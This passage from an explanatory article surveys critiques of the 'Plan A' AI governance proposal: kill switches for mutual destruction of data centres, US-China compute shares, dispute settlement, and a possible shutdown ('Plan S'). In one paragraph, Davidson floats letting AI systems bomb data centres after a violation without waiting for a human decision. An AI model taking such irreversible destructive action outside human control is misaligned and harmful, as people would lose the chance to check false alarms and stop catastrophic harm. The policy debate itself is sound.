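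The last worries him most. In nuclear deterrence, a country holds back for fear of retaliation. In *Plan A*, the same fear would discourage China from destroying American data centres after the United States cheated, because China would lose its own data centres.

China would also end up further behind. In Davidson's account, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power in 2040 and China has 20%. The countries also keep chips in cold storage, safe from the threatened destruction, in their pre-deal proportions of 80% and 8%. Mutual destruction would therefore increase the American advantage from less than 2 to 1 to 10 to 1.

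The threat would also have to cover chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them. Davidson thinks this would mean destroying most of the physical economy, and notes that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls, which cost far less. As one fix, he suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres after a violation without waiting for a human decision. This would remove human hesitation, but a false alarm could then destroy the economy.

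Davidson would rather stop building chips and factories at first and let AI improve slowly through better software. Governments could add more chips later if this went badly. But if they started by building and then found they couldn't verify the agreement, they would have to destroy a great many data centres and factories, and "people will be very reluctant to do this". One risk of his approach is that better software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does.

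*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, another critique, points out that *Plan A* has no procedure for settling disputes before either side uses the switch. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but experts would probably disagree about whether a dangerous AI project had begun. The critic also worries that a government might use the switch for unrelated reasons. For example, China might use it if its economy depended less on AI chips than America's did.

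### The authors' replies

Davidson says the *Plan A* team knows about the problem, which he raised when he commented on a draft. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the team answers it in supplementary material and with mutual destruction itself. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the threat is a fail-safe, and that *Plan A* could work without it at greater risk. He argues that without kill switches, frightened governments might fire missiles at each other's data centres, which could start a world war.

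That is a good reason to prefer switches to missiles, but it only partly answers Davidson's point that governments might use neither. China could seize American data centres more easily if they were in Mongolia, but it would still have to act first and accept losing its own data centres in Canada.

A *Plan A* author replied to the other critique that the team had debated how many rules to include and would welcome a better way to settle disputes. The author argued that open research and mutual destruction would still be a big improvement on the current situation.

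*Plan A* also treats shutting AI development down as a serious option, which it calls *Plan S*. Mowshowitz says its authors don't recommend a shutdown because they think it would be unstable and hard to win support for. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant preferred either a shutdown or a version of *Plan A* with heavy restrictions on the supply of chips, which might gain 15 to 30 years on its own. One author told another reader that *Plan S* "might even be better than Plan A".
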